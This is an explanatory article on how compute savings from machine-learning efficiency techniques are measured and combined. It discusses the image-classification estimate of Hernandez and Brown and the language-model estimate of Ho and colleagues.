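# Estimating the total compute saved by combining efficiency techniques in machine learning

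## How a compute saving is measured and how savings combine

An efficiency technique is a change to a model, its training or its data that achieves the same performance with less compute. Researchers have produced many since 2012, including new network designs, better rules for adjusting a network as it learns, cleaner training text, lower-precision number formats and shortcuts for producing answers. Papers usually report each technique's saving separately, as a factor such as "2x less compute". When a developer combines techniques, the total saving equals the product of these factors only under conditions that often do not hold.

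Forecasts of AI progress use totals of this kind. For example, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models better algorithms and data as a constant multiplier on training compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several published rates, including about 2.7x and 1.09x a year. Totals also matter for regulation, because a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute exempts more capable models each time the techniques improve.

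### Training, inference and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the network processes examples while an algorithm repeatedly measures its errors and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Inference, or serving, is the use of the trained model to answer requests. Researchers measure the compute used for both in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

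A language model's performance is usually measured by its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word fragment (token) that actually comes next. The other common measure is a benchmark score, typically the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used formula for a network with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

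L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, and if the developer splits a budget well between N and D, the two error terms combine into a single power law, L = E + K/C^γ. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted this form to small modern Transformers (the network design behind most current language models) and got E = 1.9 and γ = 0.093. With that exponent, ten times more compute removes only about 19% of the loss above 1.9.

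### Reading a saving off the curve

A saving factor is the amount of a resource that an older method, the baseline, needs to reach a target loss or score, divided by the amount the new method needs to reach the same target. When the resource is training FLOPs, the factor is called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one with the technique and one without. They then estimate the compute C′ that the baseline would need to match the better performance. The CEG is C′/C.

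In a hypothetical example, the irreducible loss is 2, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the baseline's loss by a fifth. One new method shifts the baseline's loss curve sideways, and another makes it steeper.

| Training FLOPs | Baseline loss | Shifted curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.82 |
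| 10²¹ | 3.02 | 2.82 | 2.52 |
| 10²² | 2.82 | 2.66 | 2.34 |

At a target of 3.28, the baseline needs 10²⁰ FLOPs and both new methods need 10¹⁹, so each has a CEG of 10. At a target of 2.82, the baseline needs 10²² FLOPs. The shifted method needs 10²¹, so its CEG is still 10, but the steeper method needs 10²⁰, so its CEG is 100. Testing only at 3.28 would not reveal this difference.

For this reason Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a CEG function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If both curves have the same exponent, f is a constant. If the exponent rises from γ to γ′, f grows in proportion to C^(1−γ/γ′). The steeper curve in the table has twice the baseline's exponent, so its CEG grows with the square root of the baseline's compute. A technique whose saving changes with the size of the training run is scale-dependent. (*Rethinking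 LLM Advancement* (2025) uses "compute-dependent" for techniques that do little or even harm at small budgets and help a lot at large ones.)

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With the exponent of 0.093, a technique that lowers the reducible loss by 5% has the same effect as using about 1.7x as much compute, and a 1% error in measuring that loss changes the estimated multiplier by about 11%.

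The choice of target can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that one well-known estimate of the pace of progress in image recognition could vary about tenfold with the accuracy threshold. An easy threshold makes the saving look small, because older methods can reach it with a little extra compute. If the threshold is so hard that older methods can't reach it with any amount of compute, the CEG has no finite value. A saving measured at one target also may not hold at another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) points out that a method that reaches a given quality twice as fast as its rival may reach a slightly higher quality later than the rival, or never reach it.

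A technique's CEG also depends on the benchmark, because a technique can improve one skill and not others. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human feedback, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A CEG does not count the compute used for inference. In the same survey, having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate answers improved results on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each final answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

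### When the factors multiply

Suppose a task needs 100 units of compute, and one technique halves that while another cuts it to a third. If the second still cuts compute to a third when applied after the first, compute falls from 100 to 50 to 16.7 units, a combined saving of 2 × 3 = 6x. The factors multiply, and their logarithms add, when each technique cuts compute by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as the conventional assumption in work on algorithmic progress.

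Savings multiply exactly where the cost is itself a product. For example, the FLOPs of a training run equal the number of passes over the data times the FLOPs per pass. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this to split the advantage of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, over an older network. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took about 2.6 times more FLOPs, which leaves a saving of 4.3x. This multiplication needs no experiment to justify it, because it follows from how the total is calculated. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, the growth rate of compute efficiency is likewise the sum of the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each double every two years, compute efficiency doubles every year.

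A technique usually changes more than one factor in a compute formula. For example, some training algorithms use information about the curvature of the loss to reduce the number of steps, but each step then takes more compute. In *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) identify this overhead as the main difficulty with such methods.

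### Techniques that remove the same waste

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half of them on examples the model has already learned. One technique filters those examples out before training starts, and another skips them during training. Each alone saves 2x, so the product of their savings is 4x. Together they still save 2x, because both remove the same 50 units. Techniques are sub-multiplicative when their joint saving is less than the product of their individual savings.

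Most real techniques partly overlap, and some have an entirely different effect depending on which other techniques are used. Adam, a popular optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter updates), reduces the compute needed to train Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs, the previous generation of language models, used other optimizers. Bartoldson and colleagues compared two recipes for training the same image classifier that differed only in their regularization, a set of measures against memorizing the training data. Those measures lowered accuracy in short runs and raised it in long ones. A developer who first adopts a technique that shortens training may therefore find that a previously useful technique now lowers accuracy.

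Techniques can also draw on the same tolerance for error. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Each alone may cause an acceptably small error, but Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* that the error from both can exceed the sum of the separate errors. Quantizing first may make an important weight indistinguishable from an unimportant one, so that pruning deletes the wrong one. Pruning first avoids that problem within a block of weights, but the errors can still compound when the network multiplies weights with inputs. In tests on language models, the combination added as much as 13% further error even in the better order. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for quantization and low-rank decomposition, which replaces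 a large table of weights with two thin ones. Using both lowered accuracy by much more than the sum of the separate losses. The memory savings multiply in such cases, but the model misses the performance target. Since a saving factor is defined only at equal performance, the developer has to compress less to get back to the target.

### Techniques that act on different parts of the bill

The other failure arises when the total compute is a sum, whether or not the techniques interact. Say that training a model takes 100 units of compute and serving it takes another 100, for a total of 200. One technique halves the training compute, and another cuts the serving compute by a factor of five.

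Halving training compute alone reduces total compute from 200 to 150, a saving of 1.33x. The serving technique alone reduces it from 200 to 120, a saving of 1.67x. The product of these two savings is 2.22x, but using both reduces the total to 50 + 20 = 70, so the true saving is 200/70 = 2.86x.

Halving training compute from 100 to 50 and cutting serving compute fivefold from 100 to 20 reduces the total from 200 to 70, a 2.86x saving. Multiplying the factors for the separate parts, 2 × 5 = 10x, overstates the saving, because the total can never fall by a larger factor than its most improved part. Multiplying each technique's effect on the total, 1.33 × 1.67 = 2.22x, understates it. Once training uses only 50, serving makes up two thirds of the total instead of half, so the serving technique reduces the total from 150 to 70, which is 2.14x rather than 1.67x. In general, if two techniques remove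 shares a and b of the original total without overlapping, the remaining share is 1 − a − b, while multiplying their effects on the total gives (1 − a)(1 − b), which is larger by ab.

Computer engineers know the correct formula as Amdahl's law. *Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) gives it for a workload with two parts. If the parts take up shares f₁ and f₂ and speed up by S₁ and S₂, the total speedup is 1/(f₁/S₁ + f₂/S₂). The total therefore depends on the shares, which vary considerably in practice. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so serving made up about 40% of the two combined. For the first half of 2026, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion, of which an estimated less than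 a third went on serving customers. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work. If everything other than serving counts as training, the same pair of techniques gives quite different total speedups across this range.

| Serving's share of the bill | Training halved | Serving cut fivefold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.50x | 1.36x | 2.50x |
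| 40% | 1.43x | 1.47x | 2.63x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2.86x |
| 90% | 1.05x | 3.57x | 4.35x |

The shares also change over a model's life, because training happens once but serving uses compute with every request. A popular model therefore moves down the table as serving's share grows.

### Ways to estimate a total

Researchers have five main ways to estimate the total saving from k techniques. The run counts below are minimums for a single target. Tuning each combination or tracing a whole curve multiplies the number of runs.

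| Method | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time ablation | k + 1 | A factor for each technique, and a product estimate of the total |
| Adding techniques in sequence | k + 1 | A measured total, and factors that hold for that order only |
| Full grid | 2^k | A measured total and every interaction |
| Joint measurement | 2 | A measured total, with no breakdown |
| Fit to published models | none | A trend over time, with no breakdown by technique |

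An ablation removes or reverts one component and measures what is lost. The result can differ from what is gained by adding the same component to the old setup. For example, the two techniques above get rid of the same already-learned examples, so together they save 2x. Adding either one alone to the old setup also saves 2x, and multiplying the two results gives 4x. Removing either one alone from the new setup changes nothing, because the other still removes those examples, so each appears to be worth 1x, or no saving, and the product is also 1x. Overlap therefore makes the product too high when techniques are added separately and too low when they are removed separately.

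Removing techniques one at a time and multiplying the measured savings can also overstate the total, because an old part may work badly with new ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured a joint saving of 1.33x, while the savings from their separate ablations multiplied to 3.55x. They suspect a mismatch of this kind.

Testing every combination would answer such questions, but ten techniques have 1,024 combinations. Measuring all the techniques together takes far fewer runs and is enough to find the total saving, as long as the baseline is fair. That condition matters in practice. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained an image classifier with a range of published speedup methods, nearly all of them did worse than simply training for less time with the learning-rate schedule shortened to match.

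Fitting a formula to published models' results gives an observational estimate. It requires no new controlled runs, so it is the only practical way to cover a decade of work by hundreds of teams. Ho and colleagues relate each model's loss to its size, its data and its publication date, and attribute to algorithmic progress the improvement that size and data don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Both estimates also include the effects of anything the formula omits. Newer models were usually bigger as well as better designed, so the two effects are hard to separate. If the savings from techniques depend on scale, a formula with one constant multiplier will count gains from larger training runs as gains from the passage of time.

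The method also tends to treat all developers at a given date as equally skilled. Discussing an estimate by one of its own researchers in a newsletter post, Epoch AI calls this assumption "clearly false" and reports an argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared progress came to 7.5x over its sample period, while developers differed by up to 61x in the compute they needed for the same capability.

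### Dividing the credit

Even if the total saving is measured perfectly, each technique's contribution may have no single value, because it can depend on which technique is applied first. In the training-and-serving example, a developer who halves training first will credit that step with 1.33x and the serving technique with 2.14x. If the developer applies the serving technique first, it gets 1.67x and training gets 1.71x. Both accounts are correct, and both multiply to 2.86x. Order matters even more in the case of the already-learned examples, where whichever technique comes first is credited with 2x and the other with nothing.

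Erdil and Besiroglu had the same problem when they divided progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. Their model of accuracy is nonlinear, so each factor's share depends on the order in which old values are replaced with new ones. They used the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order (six orders for three factors). Applied to the logarithms in the training-and-serving example, the Shapley value gives 1.51x to the training technique and 1.89x to the serving technique, and their product is again 2.86x.

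Averaging over all the orders in which the techniques could have been added is a fair way to divide a total saving that has already been achieved. It is a poor guide to future savings, because a developer adds a technique to one particular system, not to an average over orders. The shares also depend on the unit. When savings are measured in money instead of factors, the training technique saves 50 and the serving technique saves 80 in either order, so no averaging is needed.

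### FLOPs, time, energy and price

A saving factor can refer to any resource, and the four common measures do not change together. FLOPs are the easiest to compare across laboratories because anyone can calculate them from a model's design without knowing the hardware. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly calls the compute in scaling laws "logical compute" because it measures the work the model requires, not the physical burden of doing it.

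Wall-clock time, the time that passes from start to finish, depends on much besides the number of FLOPs, above all on how fast the chip can move numbers in and out of memory. Bartoldson and colleagues timed variants of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Splitting its layers into smaller pieces cut the FLOPs substantially but made the network slower. Removing its normalization steps, which do little arithmetic but move a lot of data, barely changed the FLOP count but made the network much faster. Similarly, FlashAttention, a reorganised way of computing a central operation in Transformers, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOPs. "Speed" can also mean either throughput, the number of requests a machine completes per second, or latency, the wait for a single answer. Handling requests in large batches improves throughput but can worsen latency.

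Energy use also depends on the hardware, and operators can reduce it by running the same chip at lower power for longer. Price is the broadest measure and the hardest to interpret. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed to train a classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy had fallen 10-fold. In a public competition with the same accuracy target, the cost of training fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That drop reflects better algorithms as well as better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the chips' capacity. The price of answers from a finished model also includes the seller's margin, so it can fall without any technical change.

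## Image classification: AlexNet's accuracy for 44 times less training compute

In May 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI produced the first widely used total of this kind. They estimated that training an image classifier to the same accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The figure is now historical, since the newest network it covers came out in May 2019. When OpenAI announced the result in *AI and efficiency*, it planned to keep tracking records in public, but a June 2025 copy of its tracker, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, lists no later networks.

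### How the 44x came about

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million of them for training. Hernandez and Brown used as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose 2012 result on ImageNet set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained AlexNet from public code, and its five best guesses included the right category for 79.1% of test images. They then trained 15 later designs, nearly all from public code with few changes to the suggested settings, and counted the passes over the training images that each needed to match 79.1%. They multiplied that count by the FLOPs per pass to get each network's training compute.

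At any date, only the cheapest network so far counts. ResNet-50 ended up far more accurate than AlexNet and reached AlexNet's level with 2.2x less compute, but GoogLeNet had already done it with 4.3x less, so ResNet-50 set no record. VGG-11, which also ended up more accurate, needed 1.4x more compute than AlexNet to get to the same level. These networks held the record:

| Network | Published | Passes needed | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
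|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

A 44-fold saving over seven years means that the compute required halved about five and a half times, and Hernandez and Brown estimate one halving every 16 months. Moore's law, taken here as a doubling of hardware's computation per dollar every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

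Each network uses all its techniques at once, so the 44x measures their combined effect. The table splits it exactly into the number of passes and the compute per pass, but the techniques' individual contributions are much harder to separate. Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity (leaving out many of the connections inside a layer), batch normalization (rescaling the values that pass between layers), residual connections (shortcuts around layers), automated search for good designs, and a better choice of network size. They assign some of the credit by elimination. If sparsity accounts for the 4.3x gain that arrived with GoogLeNet, 5.8x of ShuffleNet v2's 25x remains for normalization and residual connections, and the last 1.8x goes to the automated search behind EfficientNet. These factors multiply to about 44 only because each is calculated as what remains after the others.

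Multiplying separately measured savings doesn't reliably give the total. The inventors of batch normalization reported a 14x saving, on a different network and at a different accuracy. Multiplying that by 4.3x for sparsity gives 60x, which is already more than the 44x total. Hernandez and Brown also tried removing batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, but they couldn't get the network to learn at all, so the technique's saving factor in that network has no finite value. They warn that such gains may combine in non-linear ways that are hard to predict.

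### What the baseline contributes

The 44x result depends heavily on AlexNet's 90 passes over the training data. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30x.

The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, matters more. The standard recipes cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes through the training data, and many networks jumped to AlexNet's accuracy on pass 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a gradual decline, which often raised the measured saving by 2–4x. They did this for every network except AlexNet, so part of the 44x may come from a better schedule rather than a better design.

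Other choices favour AlexNet. Its developers had tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while the later networks were designed for much higher accuracy and got little tuning for this easier target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1x less compute. However, they count only the final training run, so the total leaves out the compute used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

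### Other targets and tasks

Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of estimate for a harder image target, for translation from English to French, and for two games.

| Older system | Newer system | Target | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet, 79.1% | 44x | 16 months |
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B1 | ImageNet, 92.9% | 10x | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61x | 6 months |
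| GNMT | Large Transformer | Translation, higher score | 9x | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8x | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2, a video game | 5x | 25 days |

The pace is nearly the same for the two image targets, which surprised Hernandez and Brown because they had expected it to depend heavily on the accuracy level. The 10x figure is rough, though. OpenAI's tracker lists the compute for that pair as 17 and 0.75 units, a ratio of 23. The 0.75 appears to cover only the forward pass, which computes the network's prediction, and to leave out the backward pass, which calculates the corrections and takes about twice as much compute. Including the backward pass lowers the ratio to about 8.

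The translation figures come from published totals rather than new training runs. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train. The Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it had matched Seq2Seq's performance about a fifth of the way through. The Transformer therefore needed about 61 times less compute to reach that performance.

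In the game results, a single laboratory repeated its own project soon after the first attempt. The original Dota 2 system also trained for ten months on a game whose publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, so some of its extra compute went to keeping up with the changes. The halving time of 25 days measures how much less compute a second attempt can need, and projecting it forward would be a mistake. Hernandez and Brown treat the game results as a separate regime from the image and translation trends.

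The compute needed for inference fell at a similar pace. A ShuffleNet model matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less inference compute after five years, and EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50's with 10 times less after three and a half years.

### Multiplying by hardware gains

Hernandez and Brown argue that gains from algorithms and gains from hardware multiply. If a dollar buys 11x as many FLOPs and a task needs 44x fewer of them, the task becomes 484x cheaper. They apply the same multiplication to the largest training runs, whose compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Combined with the 25x saving reached by 2018, that growth gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a FLOP in 2019 achieved more than a FLOP in 2012.

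The 7.5 million figure assumes that a saving measured on a small image classifier holds for far larger runs on other tasks. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative. They think 25x is more likely too low than too high, because efficiency improved faster in translation and because their method does not count reaching a capability for the first time as a gain.

Even the 484x saving holds only if the new algorithm uses the chip as efficiently as the old one did, and EfficientNet often doesn't. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) lists EfficientNet-B0 at about a tenth of ResNet-50's FLOPs per image, yet on the same NVIDIA P40 chip it processed 510 images a second, slightly fewer than ResNet-50's 536.

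FLOPs are also a poor guide to the energy used in training. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven networks for 40 passes over the same 10,000 images. ViT-B/32 has 11x the FLOPs of EfficientNet-B0 but used only 1.8x the energy. ConvNeXt-Tiny has almost the same FLOPs as ViT-B/32 but used 3.1x the energy. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to operations that do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. They ran each network once, on one type of chip, so the exact ratios may not carry over. But Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, also found that layers with equal FLOPs took unequal times on a newer chip. A published correction formula generally underestimated those times, even after they refitted it to that chip.

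Price comparisons also depend on the baseline. The 184-fold fall in the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy is measured from a run that cost $2,323 in October 2017. Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the competition's results table, also lists a $1,113 run from the same month on a different cloud machine. The fall is 88-fold when measured from that run.

### A faster rate from a statistical fit

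Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the pace without training anything. They collected the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and publication year of more than a hundred published ImageNet models. Their formula makes accuracy the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with effective data and the other with effective compute, C:

C = a + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

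Each year of progress adds 0.159 to C. Without that progress, a developer would need 2.8x as much compute to add the same amount, so the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refit the formula to many random resamples of the data and estimate a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

Over seven years, halving the required compute every nine months compounds to a reduction of about 650x, compared with 44x for the 16-month halving time. The ends of the interval around the nine-month estimate correspond to reductions of 10x and about two million x. Since 16 months lies well inside that interval, the two results may not disagree.

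Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap, and neither is fully convincing. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes progress look slow. But from their own data they estimate a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy (the share of first guesses that are right), slightly below AlexNet's 63%, and 6.7 months at 80%. It falls sharply only at 88%, to 0.67 months. An easy target therefore can't account for most of the difference.

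Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown gave the old networks the benefit of modern software libraries. But faster libraries reduce running time, not the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. The choice of models seems a more likely cause. Erdil and Besiroglu used only originally published results, not re-implementations, and excluded networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

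Their fit also suggests that algorithms' share of the improvement fell over time, from 65% between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to 34% between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a much larger later network. Ho and colleagues later took a similar approach to language models, where the estimated saving for 2012 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold.

### Savings that leave the FLOP count unchanged

A developer can also train the same network on the same images with much less energy. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* for a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it on ImageNet with one NVIDIA RTX A6000 card and used a wattmeter on the whole server to measure how many images it processed per joule.

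| Change | Images per joule, relative to no optimizations |
|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs | no gain |
| Compilation | about 1.08x |
| TensorFloat-32 | 1.63x |
| Mixed precision | 2.88x |
| Mixed precision with twice the batch size | 2.95x |
| Mixed precision, compilation and Flash attention | about 4x |

Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. TensorFloat-32 lowers the precision less. Compilation translates the network's operations into programs better suited to the chip. CUDA Graphs only reduce the delay in launching such programs, and that delay evidently wasn't limiting this workload's speed.

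The factors in the table don't all multiply. TensorFloat-32 and mixed precision speed up the same multiplications, so a developer gets only one of the two gains. Flash attention, in the versions tested, works only with mixed precision and has no separate factor. If the other two gains multiply, flash attention accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.25x. The table also measures gains in images processed, not in the energy needed to reach a given accuracy. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that lower precision and larger batches may change how long the network has to train, so the true saving could differ from 4x.

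They repeated the test on versions of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train networks, from late 2020 to mid-2026. With all optimizations off, efficiency barely changed. With all available optimizations on, it rose 27% by version 1.13, then fell 25% with version 2.0. Version 2.1 was 43% more efficient than 1.13, and version 2.2 added 9%, after which efficiency levelled off at a net gain of about 2x. Users who kept the default settings lost efficiency with version 1.12, which switched TensorFloat-32 off to protect numerical accuracy. The earlier defaults had been about 85% more efficient.

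The same software can also have opposite effects on different chips. On NVIDIA's Pascal cards, from 2016 and 2017, mixed precision about doubled training time. The next generation in the test, Turing, was about 5x as efficient as Pascal, and the two after that were about 2x as efficient as Turing, partly because newer cards support more of the optimizations. Multiplying those hardware gains by the 4x from software therefore counts some of the improvement twice.

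## Language models from 2012 to 2023: a 22,000-fold saving estimated from published results

Ho and colleagues estimate that by 2023, language models needed about 22,000 times less training compute than in 2014 to reach the same performance. They fitted a formula to published results, calculated a yearly rate from it, and compounded that rate over nine years, rather than retraining old models as Hernandez and Brown did for image classifiers. No pair of models in Ho and colleagues' data shows a saving that large.

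### The data and the formula

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers published between 2012 and 2023. About 231 of the models had the test result, publication date, parameter count and training data size needed for the analysis. They used at most three models from any one paper so that a few papers with many models would not dominate the analysis.

The test results come from three standard text collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. Papers report them as perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

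The formula is the scaling law given earlier, with one change. It replaces the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. The rates g_N and g_D measure how quickly newer methods get more out of each parameter and each token. The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as the model and the data grow. A and B set the size of the two error terms and have separate values for each of the three test collections. The preferred version sets the irreducible loss E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it well.

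Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula, which differed in the form of the equation and in how strongly the fitting penalised large coefficients. To test each variant, they repeatedly left out one model, fitted the formula to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing result. The preferred variant accounts for about 91% of the variation in these held-out results, but several others did about as well, including some in which the exponents change over time.

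### From the fit to a halving time

In the preferred fit, β is 0.030, so doubling the training data lowers the data term of the loss by only about 2%. Each year of progress lowers the same term by 3.7%, as much as multiplying the data by about 3.5. In the formula, the yearly decline is β·g_D = 0.038, so g_D = 0.038/0.030 = 1.27. The same calculation for parameters gives g_N = −0.001/0.083 = −0.01, or practically no progress.

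Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to about 1.25. The halving time is ln 2 divided by that sum, which is 0.55 years or 6.6 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data, the median was 6.1 months, and 90% of the results lay between 3.3 and 11.3 months. Pooling the different versions of the formula gave a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Ho and colleagues rounded this pooled estimate for the paper's headline result, a halving about every 8 months with a range of 2 to 22.

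The sum of the two rates is much better established than the split between them. Resamples with a higher rate for parameters tend to have a lower rate for data, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, later wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

### How the rate compounds

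The data begin in 2012, but the 22,000-fold estimate covers only 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. Nine years at one halving every 7.5 months is 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Rounding the halving time to 8 months would give 12,000x over the same nine years, or 93,000x over the full eleven years from 2012.

| Halving time | Saving per year | Over 9 years | Over 11 years |
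|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64x | 2^54, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2^66, or 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 6.1 months | 3.9x | 210,000x | 3.3 million x |
| 7.5 months | 3.0x | 22,000x | 200,000x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 12,000x | 93,000x |
| 22 months | 1.5x | 30x | 64x |

The interval is so wide because any error in the rate compounds every year. One year at the fastest rate in the interval saves as much compute as eleven years at the slowest. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short halving times.

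The data better support a slower rate. As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier model's loss with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from NVIDIA, halved every 11.7 months. For another reference model, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates compound to savings of about 600x and 90x. Ho and colleagues preferred the full fit because each of these trends rests on a handful of models from a few recent years. Still, a saving in the hundreds is much closer to the observed savings than 22,000x is.

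*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses the figures from the March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues, which reported 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version has a wider interval because Ho and colleagues later corrected errors in the data and pooled a wider variety of formulas.

### What the fit attributes to progress

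The Transformer is one of the improvements that the formula attributes to the calendar year. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for it, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 34.5x. They also calculated that the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a budget between parameters and data saves up to 1.6x on large runs. If those two savings multiply, they account for about 15x of the 22,000x and leave some 1,400x for everything else. (Gundlach and colleagues later argued from experiments that most of the total comes from a few changes whose savings grow with the size of the run.)

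Some of the remainder may come from changes in how models are tested. At the fitted rate, perplexity falls by about 10% a year. Undoing some artificial formatting in WikiText-103 can alone lower perplexity by about 10%, and splitting words into fragments lowered it by about 30% in one older model. Such changes happen once, so they are unlikely to produce a decade-long trend, but they can distort comparisons between particular years. Newer models also read longer stretches of text before each prediction. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the resulting reduction in loss is 10–60% as large as the reduction they attribute to algorithms.

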